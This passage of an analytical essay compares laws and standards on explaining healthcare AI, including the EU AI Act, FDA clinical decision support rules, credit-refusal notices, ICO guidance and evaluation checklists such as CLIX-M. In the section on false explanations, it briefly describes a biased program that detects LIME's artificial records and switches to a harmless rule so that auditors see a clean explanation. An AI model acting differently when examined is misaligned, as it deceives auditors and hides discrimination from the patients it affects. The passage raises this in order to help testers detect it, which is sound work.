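Medical devices may never face Articles 13 and 14 in full. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a more far-reaching proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the primary framework. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for medical devices that use AI. The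 committee also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, but its vote does not change the law. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

### Whether Article 86 reaches medical devices

The AI Act provides its own right to an explanation in Article 86 (current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). The right covers people if a deployer makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Article sets no deadline for providing these explanations.

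Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies even if the decision is not fully automated. If Herbert, the manager who rejected April on a hiring system's recommendation, had read her application himself, she could still claim under Article 86, whereas the GDPR right might not apply. It is less certain what explanation she would get, because "the main elements of the decision" could mean only the grounds Herbert relied on, without what drove the system's recommendation. If the system had marked her down because of her race and Herbert didn't know, an honest account of his grounds would not mention it.

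Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls under Annex I, so a patient whom doctors treat for pneumonia partly because of an X-ray program's output has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

Annex III does list some healthcare AI, including systems that triage emergency patients, systems that set prices or assess risk for health insurance, and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services such as healthcare. A triage program may also be a medical device, and the 2026 regulation states which assessment procedure applies in that case. Article 86 does not exclude a listed system because it is also a device, so a patient whom triage software placed low in the queue could probably invoke the article. Tom, who was low on the list for a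 kidney, would have to show that the ranking counted as assessing eligibility for a public service, which is arguable.

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, but probably no one can use it yet. The rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems also covers deployers and, read literally, includes every Annex III system now in use. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since lawmakers who wanted to delay Article 86 could have listed it with the other postponed provisions.

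The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that this may limit the right's practical effect, because the GDPR already provides a similar one. That is true of fully automated refusals, but Article 86 could add a good deal for decisions like Herbert's. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. April could do that only if "main elements" included what the system had counted against her.

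### The American test for clinical software

American law uses explanation differently, as a condition for avoiding regulation. In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical software from the definition of a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, most of which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out:

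1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns in such signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

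The pneumonia severity score described earlier could meet all four criteria. If a program displays the score beside the guideline that recommends admission, a doctor can recalculate the score and decide whether the guideline suits the patient. The X-ray program fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, however well it explains its output. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients fails the third.

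The FDA sets out its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier. According to Frier Levitt, a law firm, the agency recommends that developers identify the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm.

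These recommendations only partly match the fourth criterion. For example, an opaque model might read patients' records and recommend antibiotics for possible sepsis. A doctor who knows that the model was right for 90% of patients in a study has a reason to rely on it, but the criterion exists so that the doctor does not have to. To review the basis for treating this patient, the doctor needs facts about the patient, such as falling blood pressure and a rising lactate level, and a source that links them to sepsis. Whether the model used those facts matters less, provided that the doctor can judge from them whether antibiotics are right. The fourth criterion is therefore closer to requiring a justification than a faithful explanation.

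A doctor also needs time to review a recommendation independently, and an alert that gives them thirty seconds to act leaves little, however good its list of reasons. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for urgent decisions as a device. The new version removes most of that language, but the agency will consider both the urgency of the decision and how automated the software is when it applies the fourth criterion, National Law Review reports. This fits the evidence that people check an output when checking takes little effort.

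The criterion depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a developer doesn't have to show that doctors actually reject its bad recommendations. If software fails the test, the FDA regulates it as a device, and the developer usually has to show that it is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. American law thus accepts opaque systems with evidence about their performance, and exempts some reviewable ones from giving the regulator that evidence. The exemption makes sense for a score that any doctor can recalculate, but it is riskier for a model whose list of reasons only looks reviewable, because nobody at the FDA will have tested the model first.

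### Transparency principles and health records

In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued nonbinding transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices. Under the principles, developers should give patients, clinicians, hospital managers and others the information each of them needs, when they need it. This includes the device's purpose, performance, known biases and gaps in the data behind it. Developers should also describe the device's logic when that is available and understandable. Article 13 of the AI Act likewise puts evidence about the system first and makes explanation of its outputs conditional.

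Since January 2025, a binding federal rule has required companies that want federal certification for their electronic health record software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply with it. These include the tool's intended use, uses to avoid, the data behind it, and its test results, including those on outside data. None of the attributes explains the tool's output for a particular patient. Clinicians and other users at the hospital can look up the attributes, but patients have no right to see them.

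These disclosures would help with the Epic program that hospitals adopted early in the pandemic without an independent test, because hospitals could at least see that the entry for outside validation was blank. But the rule does not require testing, and it allows a blank entry when the information does not exist. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the source attributes, which it called "model cards", as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. The existing duty remains in place until the department adopts a final rule.

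### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, long before most lenders used machine learning, American credit applicants have had a right to learn why they were refused. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days. It must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot merely cite its internal policy or a score that was too low.

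Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that denies credit must disclose its actual reasons, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not say how a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice gives a rather thin explanation of the decision and does not justify it.

For a scoring system, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and an applicant scores 50:

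| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 14 | 22 |
| Time in current job | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Existing debt | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Payment history | 24 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 62 | 70 |

The first method gives time in the current job as the main reason, with the applicant 10 points short, followed by debt, at 6. Income is the smallest of the three shortfalls. The second method puts income first, also 10 points short, followed by time in the job, at 9. Both answers are lawful explanations of the same refusal, but they lead to different advice. An applicant given the first might wait before reapplying, while one given the second might look for better-paid work. Even when the score is a simple sum, the main reason depends on a comparison that the applicant never sees. SHAP scores also depend on the average from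 which they start.

A lender using an opaque model first needs a way to find out which factors drove a refusal. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated that lenders have no exemption for complex algorithms and cannot use a model that prevents them from giving accurate reasons. That statement was guidance, but the statute itself requires specific reasons. A lender that takes its reasons from an approximation like LIME therefore runs a legal risk, because those reasons may include a factor that did not drive the refusal.

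US law thus entitles a refused borrower to learn more about the cause of a decision than a patient whose treatment follows an AI's recommendation. The difference is partly justified, because Congress wanted to expose discrimination by lenders, whose interests differ from their applicants', and there is no objective test, like a blood test, for checking a refusal. But the same reasons apply when a hospital or insurer uses AI to ration care, and the device rules do not require equivalent notice to patients.

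### Six types of explanation in the United Kingdom

The UK has its own version of the GDPR. Since February 2026, amendments in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 have allowed fully automated decisions in more situations. People subject to a significant automated decision are still entitled to information about it and can contest it or have a human intervene. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data. As in the EU, these rules do not usually cover a diagnosis that a doctor makes with an AI's help.

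The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, goes further in guidance that it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. They distinguish six types of explanation, and each can describe either the process behind a system or the outcome in a particular case. The ICO's *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis* applies them to a neural network that looks for tumours on MRI scans:

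| Type | What the patient might learn | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Which area of the scan the system flagged, and how the doctors used the result | Explanation of the output and the decision |
| Responsibility | Who reviewed the result, and whom to ask about it | A way to query the decision |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is | Evidence about the system |
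| Impact | What the diagnosis means for them and what happens next | Reasons for the decision |
| Data | What data trained and tested the system | Evidence about the system |
| Fairness | Whether the data represent patients like them | Evidence about the system |

The hospital starts by choosing which types of explanation matter most to patients. A clinician gives the first four face to face, and data and fairness follow in a leaflet, email or app. The developers add saliency maps because the network is opaque. Before staff use the system, the hospital trains them to interpret error rates, to treat the result as one part of their decision, and to examine whether the result rests on appropriate logic. The radiologist receives the system's probability and a map of the suspicious area, and passes both to the rest of the team with details of the system's performance. An oncologist then shows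 the patient the scan and the map. The doctors also tell the patient how confident they are in the result, given the system's record and the other clinical evidence.

Much of this is sensible, because the patient learns what the system contributed, who is answerable, and why the doctors agree or disagree with it, which is more than Article 86 would require. The map is the weak point. It shows at most where the network responded, not what it responded to, and the tests described earlier found that some maps barely depend on the network. Yet the ICO expects the map to give radiologists a clearer understanding of the clinical basis of the prediction, and calls it an intuitive way to help patients understand. A patient who sees a bright patch over a tumour will probably believe that the computer saw what the doctor sees. The oncologist could avoid this by pointing to the tumour on the plain scan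 and explaining the biopsy result, then adding that the system flagged the same area.

The order of the layers is also open to question. Suppose the system finds 95% of tumours overall but only 80% in patients with a metal implant, which distorts MRI images. If the system clears the scan of a patient with an implant, that patient would hear the 95% figure from the clinician and find the 80% figure only in the leaflet, if at all. The ICO includes context among the factors for choosing an explanation, so a hospital could move such a fact to the first layer and still follow the guidance.

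The ICO describes the rationale type in this example as "justifying the reasoning behind the outcome", which merges explanation with justification. In its guidance, the ICO also asks for an account of how the doctors themselves weighed the evidence, so the patient can get a justification even when the map provides none.

### The claim about Australia

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation does not ban healthcare AI whose individual outputs can't be explained, and good documentation can probably satisfy Article 13 of the AI Act, which does not yet apply. Prince and Savulescu write that strict regulations in places such as Australia and Europe prohibit opaque AI in healthcare without adequate transparency. For Europe, this is too strong if transparency means explaining individual outputs.

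The claim also seems too strong for Australia. The country has no general AI statute, and in December 2025 its government chose to rely mainly on existing laws. The Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates most diagnostic software as a medical device, and manufacturers must hold evidence that it is safe and performs as intended. The agency exempts some decision support software from some of the medical device rules if it does not analyse images or signals and does not replace a clinician's judgement. This exemption resembles the American one, and failing to qualify does not make a product illegal in either country.

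From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. A patient could learn from such a policy that a hospital uses software to rank people for surgery, but not the reasons for their own ranking.

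Prince and Savulescu would be right in a weaker sense, since a developer could not expect approval in either place if it told the regulator nothing about how it had built and tested its system. But this only requires evidence about the system, which a developer can provide for an opaque program through good trials.

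## Standards proposed for explainable AI in healthcare

Laws that mention explanations seldom specify how good an explanation must be or how to test it. Standards bodies, researchers and medical societies have proposed standards to fill this gap, nearly all voluntary. Some proposals call for explanations of individual outputs, while others mainly call for evidence about the system. Few require a test of whether an explanation is faithful.

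### NIST's four principles

NIST, the US standards institute, specialises in measurement, and it published a set of general principles partly as a step towards measuring the quality of explanations. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, accept that some systems need no explanations. For those that do, they propose four principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or for the process behind them.
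- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation is faithful to how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no quality standard for explanations. An X-ray program that attached the same fluent paragraph to every report of pneumonia would satisfy it, and probably the meaningful principle too.

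Researchers can test whether an explanation is meaningful by having people predict what the system will do with a new case, or how its output would change if the input changed. They can also measure how quickly and accurately people complete a task with the explanation, or ask people to rate the explanation.

To test explanation accuracy, researchers often delete the parts of an image that a heat map marks as important and measure how far the system's score falls. If the map is faithful, covering the marked patch of a chest X-ray should lower the pneumonia score more than covering another area of the same size. But the score may fall simply because an X-ray with a black square on it is unlike anything in the training data. Some researchers therefore delete the marked pixels from all the images, retrain the system and measure how much accuracy it loses. The altered images are then part of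 the training data, but the test is of a new model. A loss of accuracy shows that the pixels carried useful information, but doesn't show that the original model used it.

Phillips and colleagues found little work on testing knowledge limits and described no such tests. In their example, a bird-identification program should decline to answer when given a picture of an apple or a blurred picture of a bird. This principle may matter most to patients. In the earlier validation example, a program that declined to classify films from the portable machine would have avoided 20 of its 50 errors.

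None of the four principles has a pass mark, and two can conflict because a detailed explanation may be accurate but hard to follow. People do not always meet the principles either. Phillips and colleagues cite research which found that most types of explanation forensic scientists give juries were misleading or easy to misunderstand.

### ISO/IEC TS 6254 and IEEE 7001

In September 2025 ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, published TS 6254, on the explainability of AI systems. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or experts are not yet ready to agree on a full standard. Its stated scope is to describe approaches and methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, including developers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", the people whom a system's outputs affect (ISO/IEC, 2025). A developer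 can use the document to choose a method and plan its evaluation, but a hospital would probably learn little about whether the explanations are good from a claim that the developer had followed it. An annex to the ISO/IEC draft lists concerns that include confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion.

IEEE 7001 is a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from IEEE, an engineering association. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences, such as users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, a low level requires little more than a manual, and a higher one requires a function that explains what the system has just done. An assessor can check which level a system has reached, but whoever specifies the system decides which level it needs.

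*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) concludes that developers still have no universally applicable definition or guide for explainability. It defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding, then proposes adding a requirement that the information be correct. This matters because a false explanation can also leave people feeling that they understand.

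### Minimum content for doctors and patients

In *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should explain what a model means for clinical decisions rather than how it works. At a minimum, doctors should know where the data came from, how developers used them, the risk of bias, how well the system performs and how uncertain its outputs are. Doctors and patients also need to know what part the AI played in a decision and who is responsible for it.

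Their examples show why this information can be more useful than the mathematics. A doctor who knows that a program for assessing ovarian cysts uses only the scan can also consider the patient's age, menopausal status and family history. A doctor who knows that a melanoma program works only on good photographs can disregard its output for a poor one.

Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues would require more explanation when the risk is higher. They would accept less for a program that diagnoses nail fungus than for one that diagnoses heart attacks, and less when the output is one part of a wider assessment. They do not specify how many criteria each level of risk requires. They regard explaining the algorithm as "neither completely necessary nor sufficient", so most of what they call explainability is evidence about the system.

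One proposed fallback for treatment recommendations that developers can only partly explain is to accept them more readily if they agree with clinical guidelines. The guideline gives the doctor a good reason for the treatment, but a doctor who accepts only recommendations that match the guideline could have read it instead. The fallback therefore doesn't help in cases where the AI might add something.

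The World Health Organization took a similarly flexible position in its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. Under one of its six principles, on transparency and explainability, developers should publish enough information for public debate before anyone uses a system, explain the system as far as possible in terms that suit the audience, and test it rigorously in the settings where clinicians will use it. According to the guidance, making a system more explainable may make it less accurate. Because developers need to explain a system only "as far as possible", the developer of an opaque system has little to prove.

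FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline published in 2025, is more specific about testing. As *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* points out, the FUTURE-AI guidelines do not make explainability mandatory, but recommend discussing the need for it before developing a model. The 2025 version has two recommendations on the subject:

- Developers should decide with clinicians and other users whether a tool needs explanations, what the explanations are for and which risks to watch for, such as overreliance.
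- If the tool has explanations, developers should use computational methods to check that they are correct, and then study how they affect users' satisfaction, confidence and clinical performance.

This proposal comes closest of the medical ones to testing both faithfulness and usefulness. It sets no minimum score for either, and a developer who decides that a tool needs no explanations can skip both tests.

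### Scoring explanations with CLIX-M

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, offer the most detailed proposal for evaluating explanations. They drew its 14 items from a study of ethical risks in developing clinical AI and from published research. The items fall into four groups:

- Purpose: what the explanations are for.
- Clinical attributes: whether they are relevant, fit clinical reasoning and help clinicians act. Clinicians rate each of these on a four-point scale.
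- Decision attributes: whether they are correct, how certain they are, whether different methods agree, how the developer combined methods, and whether they capture causes.
- Model attributes: what they reveal about the patient's course, bias and errors, what the findings mean, and what the limits of the method are.

Under one of the items on errors, developers compare the main factors behind right and wrong outputs and report how far they overlap. This is close to the information needed for the likelihood ratio described earlier, but Brankovic and colleagues do not require developers to withhold explanations that look the same for right and wrong outputs.

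The item on correctness is weaker. Developers compare explanations with a "ground truth", and for images the suggested measures are those Saporta and colleagues used to test whether a heat map agrees with a radiologist's outline. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 studies of explainable medical imaging, classifies overlap with experts' outlines as a measure of plausibility, and counts only tests that delete or insert parts of the image as measures of faithfulness. This classification is better because a radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, not what the program used.

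The advice on actionability could make explanations less faithful. Brankovic and colleagues note that a long hospital stay predicts that a patient will get worse, but clinicians can do nothing about it. They recommend that screens for clinicians show only highly relevant, actionable factors, with others as optional context. If a warning score is high mostly because the patient has been in hospital for three weeks, but the screen shows only a slightly raised breathing rate, the clinician would reasonably conclude that the breathing rate caused the warning.

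The checklist is provisional, and Brankovic and colleagues plan a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions in rounds until they largely agree. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes more broadly that no validated instrument yet measures both an explanation's technical fidelity and its clinical relevance.

### Trust based on performance

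The European Society for Organ Transplantation puts performance first. In its position paper, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, write that trust should rest on "performance, not promise". They want studies to report the following:

- discrimination, which is how well a system separates patients who will have an outcome from those who will not;
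- calibration, which is whether its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs;
- results at hospitals that did not supply the training data;
- results for subgroups of patients;
- how the researchers handled missing data.

In the longer term, they expect the most convincing evidence to come from studies in which patients do better, or clinicians decide better, than under current practice. They accept that SHAP scores have shown promise in predicting transplant outcomes, but warn of an "explainability paradox", in which an explanation makes clinicians more confident in a wrong output. They therefore want developers to evaluate explanations and not offer them in place of validation.

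The paper represents expert opinion. A working group that included surgeons, ethicists and transplant recipients agreed on the wording through discussion, without a formal vote, and a survey of the society's members gave broadly consistent results. The position suits a program that predicts how long a transplanted kidney will last better than one that decides who receives the kidney. Tom, who was low in the queue, could accept that a prediction was accurate and still dispute whether expected survival should count for more than time spent waiting. Kourounis and colleagues list bias in organ allocation among the problems that still need transplant-specific ethical guidance.

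They also recommend reporting guidelines, which set out what researchers should include in a published study. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or test prediction models. Researchers who follow it report the data, the patients, how they handled missing values, what they did about fairness, and performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. They also describe the model in enough detail for others to run it. Brankovic and colleagues argue that TRIPOD+AI does not fully cover how researchers should evaluate explanations or how clinicians should use them.

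DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies of decision support with real patients. Researchers who follow it report who used the system, how the outputs appeared on screen, what errors and harms occurred, and how easy the system was to use. They also report how often users agreed with the system and why they did not follow its advice when they disagreed. Such a study could therefore reveal overreliance even if nobody had tested the explanations separately.

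These guidelines govern what researchers disclose. A study can report every item and show that the system is poor.

### Keeping explainability in standards

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) respond to those who would leave explainability out of standards, including Ghassemi and colleagues. They argue that developers can evaluate every tool thoroughly and decide separately whether it needs explanations, so the choice between evaluation and explainability is a false one. A tool that predicts complications may need explanations if clinicians are supposed to judge the reasons behind the prediction, while software that reconstructs images in the background may not.

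Their best argument is that an explanation can reveal that a model relies on something clinically absurd, such as the false rule about asthma and pneumonia, so the developer can discard the model before enrolling anyone in a trial. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients are often unlike those in ordinary practice. This argument gives developers a good reason to use explanations, but it does not show that clinicians need to see them.

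Cinà and colleagues also think critics generalise too much from images. A single pixel means nothing on its own, but a glucose level in a health record does, so a clinician can judge whether it is a sensible basis for a prediction. The score an explanation gives the glucose level may still not reflect how the model used it.

They compare explanations to p-values, which many researchers misuse but should not abandon for that reason. The comparison is imperfect because a p-value has a known meaning and controls a known kind of error if its assumptions hold, while a heat map has no comparable guarantee.

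The proposed guidelines would allow explanation techniques without prescribing one, but would require developers to argue for the technique they chose. This requirement would be more useful if the argument had to include a test of the technique on the system in question. Otherwise, a developer could defend Grad-CAM by saying that most other developers use it.

### Causes and audiences

Mattioli and Pelillo derive three principles from the philosophy of medicine. Explanations should support intervention, because doctors aim to change the course of a disease, not just predict it. Explanations should also suit their audience, giving physicians causal detail, patients a clear narrative and regulators auditable evidence. Finally, developers should test whether explanations produce justified trust, treating plausibility and faithfulness as separate properties.

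Unlike a heat map, a method called GANterfactual takes a chest X-ray that a program classified as pneumonia and generates a slightly altered version that the program would classify differently. A clinician can compare the two images to see which changes were enough to alter the output. Developers can test this, like any counterfactual explanation, by running the program on the altered X-ray.

This is an improvement, but it does not fully satisfy the principle about intervention, because the altered image shows how to change the program's output, and a doctor wants to know how to change the patient's health. If the program relied on the corner marker, the altered film might just lack the marker. A developer would learn a great deal from that, but it would not help a doctor choose a treatment. The study behind the method also tested people without medical expertise, so it does not show that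 physicians would diagnose more accurately with it.

### The proposals compared

The table compares NIST's principles with the medical proposals and the reporting guidelines. "None" means the proposal has no specific requirement of that kind.

| Proposal | Audience | Required content | Test of faithfulness | Test with users | Evidence of performance | Reasons for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
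| Phillips and colleagues (NIST) | Anyone who receives an explanation | Evidence or reasons for the output or process | Several methods, no pass mark | Whether people understand | Confidence and design limits | None |
| Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues | Doctors and patients | Data, bias, performance, uncertainty | None | None | Yes | The AI's part in the decision |
| World Health Organization | Public, users, regulators | Published information, explained as far as possible | None | None | Testing where clinicians will use the system | None |
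| FUTURE-AI | Clinicians and other users | Whatever developers and users agree on | Computational check | Satisfaction, confidence, clinical performance | Yes | None |
| Brankovic and colleagues (CLIX-M) | Clinicians, developers, reviewers | 14 items about explanations | Indirect at best | Clinicians' ratings | Comparison of right and wrong outputs | Partly, through actionability |
| Kourounis and colleagues | Transplant professionals and patients | Purpose, data, strengths, limits | None | Evaluation of any explanations | Yes, including patient outcomes | None |
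| Cinà and colleagues | Clinicians and developers | Argument for the chosen technique | None | None | Yes, as a separate requirement | None |
| Mattioli and Pelillo | Physicians, patients, regulators | Causal, statistical or narrative account | Required, method left open | Effect on trust | Yes, alongside trust | Reasons for an intervention |
| TRIPOD+AI | Readers of research | Data, model, analysis, results | None | None | Yes | None |
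| DECIDE-AI | Readers of early clinical studies | Users, setting, outputs, errors | None | Usability and agreement | Early evidence | Why users departed from advice |

Six of the ten proposals include no test of faithfulness, and six do not require reasons for the decision. Most concern the system or its outputs, and few address what a clinician should tell a patient about why a treatment is right.

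### Two sets of evidence for the X-ray program

Suppose the developer of the chest X-ray program wants to satisfy CLIX-M and has added heat maps so that clinicians can see what led to each output. The developer states that purpose, then recruits several radiologists to rate the maps for relevance, coherence and usefulness. Other radiologists outline the signs of pneumonia, and the developer measures how often the strongest point on each map falls inside the outline. The developer compares different heat-map methods, examines the maps for both correct and incorrect outputs, looks for bias and reports the limits.

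Suppose the test set includes 200 patients with pneumonia whom the program correctly flagged. On 160 of the films, the program responded to the white patch. On the other 40, which came from the portable machine, it responded to the marker in the corner. A faithful map would have its strongest point inside the radiologists' outline on 160 films, or 80%. A second method marks the palest area of the lungs, regardless of what the program responded to, and that area is inside the outline on 190 films, or 95%. The unfaithful method scores higher for correctness, and radiologists would probably also find its maps more coherent.

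Comparing the methods should show that they disagree on the portable films, but not which one is right. Brankovic and colleagues suggest that developers can reduce such disagreements by combining several methods, for instance through a majority vote. But if two of three methods tend to highlight pale areas, the vote would remove the only warning about the marker.

A test from the NIST report would show which map marks the area the program relies on. The developer covers the area each map marks and reruns the program. On the portable films, covering the white patch barely changes the pneumonia score, while covering the marker lowers it sharply.

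A developer who followed Kourounis and colleagues instead would report the AUC, test the program at other hospitals and check its calibration, but would not need a heat map. These criteria were written for transplantation but apply easily to X-rays. Calibration needs a separate check because a program can rank patients perfectly and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 10% chance of pneumonia, and 30 of them have it. With the earlier treatment threshold of 20%, a clinician who believed the program would leave all 100 untreated, although treating them would do more good than harm on average.

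The developer would also report results for patients scanned on the portable machine. The earlier figure of 60% came from only 50 patients. To know the rate to within about 5 percentage points, the developer would need around 370 such patients. If portable films make up 5% of the total, the developer would have to collect about 7,400 films or seek out more portable ones.

Finally, the developer would need evidence that the program improves care. A trial could provide this by randomly assigning patients to clinicians who work with or without the program. It would need about 2,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 85% to 88%.

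The performance evidence is the better basis for deciding whether a hospital should use the program, provided the developer reports results for portable films separately. A faithful heat map could prompt the developer to do that, which is a good reason to add a deletion test to CLIX-M rather than abandon the checklist. The clinician would still have to use the fever, the blood tests and the patient's wishes to justify antibiotics to the patient, because neither the performance evidence nor the heat map shows why they are the right treatment.

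### What a false explanation could pass

An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful could satisfy NIST's explanation and meaningful principles, as well as CLIX-M's items on relevance, coherence, actionability and correctness. It could also score well on FUTURE-AI's measures of user satisfaction and confidence. It should fail NIST's explanation accuracy principle and FUTURE-AI's computational check, but only if the developer chooses a suitable test.

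Some tests of faithfulness can be cheated. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a biased program behaved differently when LIME was examining it. LIME feeds a program altered copies of a record, and these often look artificial. An insurer's program could rely on race for real patients but switch to a harmless rule whenever it detected an artificial record, so LIME would report the harmless rule. A tester who compared LIME's account with the program's behaviour on the same artificial records would find a close match and wrongly conclude that the explanation was faithful. Testers can make such cheating harder by using real records and changing them only in realistic ways.

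### Whether the standards have changed practice

There is little evidence that these standards have changed how developers explain clinical AI, and none of the sources discussed here shows that any standard has improved patient care. This is not surprising, since several of the proposals are less than two years old.

*Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood glucose prediction in people with diabetes, matched its evaluation to the CLIX-M checklist. Clinicians compared the model's decision paths with standard protocols. The researchers looked for published evidence to support thresholds the model had found, such as a body temperature of 36°C, and concluded that the explanations met the requirement for clinical plausibility. The study shows that researchers can apply the checklist, but a sensible explanation would pass this kind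 of review even if it had nothing to do with the model's calculation.

Agencies that decide whether health services should pay for a technology have more power to change what developers do. Farah, Murris and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies*, reviewed guidelines from eight countries. All of the guidelines covered performance, interpretability and explainability in some form, but none provided a method for measuring them. In France, companies seeking reimbursement for an AI-based device must address explainability in their application. Assessors want to know which factors influence the system's decisions and how the company identified them. A company could answer with a list of SHAP scores, but assessors would have no standard way to check whether the scores were faithful to the system.

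Experience with the original 2015 TRIPOD guideline also suggests that publishing a standard does not ensure that researchers follow it. Andaur Navarro and colleagues examined 152 studies of machine learning models for clinical prediction published several years after the guideline. They found in 2022 that the typical study reported only about 39% of the recommended items. Some items may have been hard to apply to machine learning, which was one reason for writing TRIPOD+AI.
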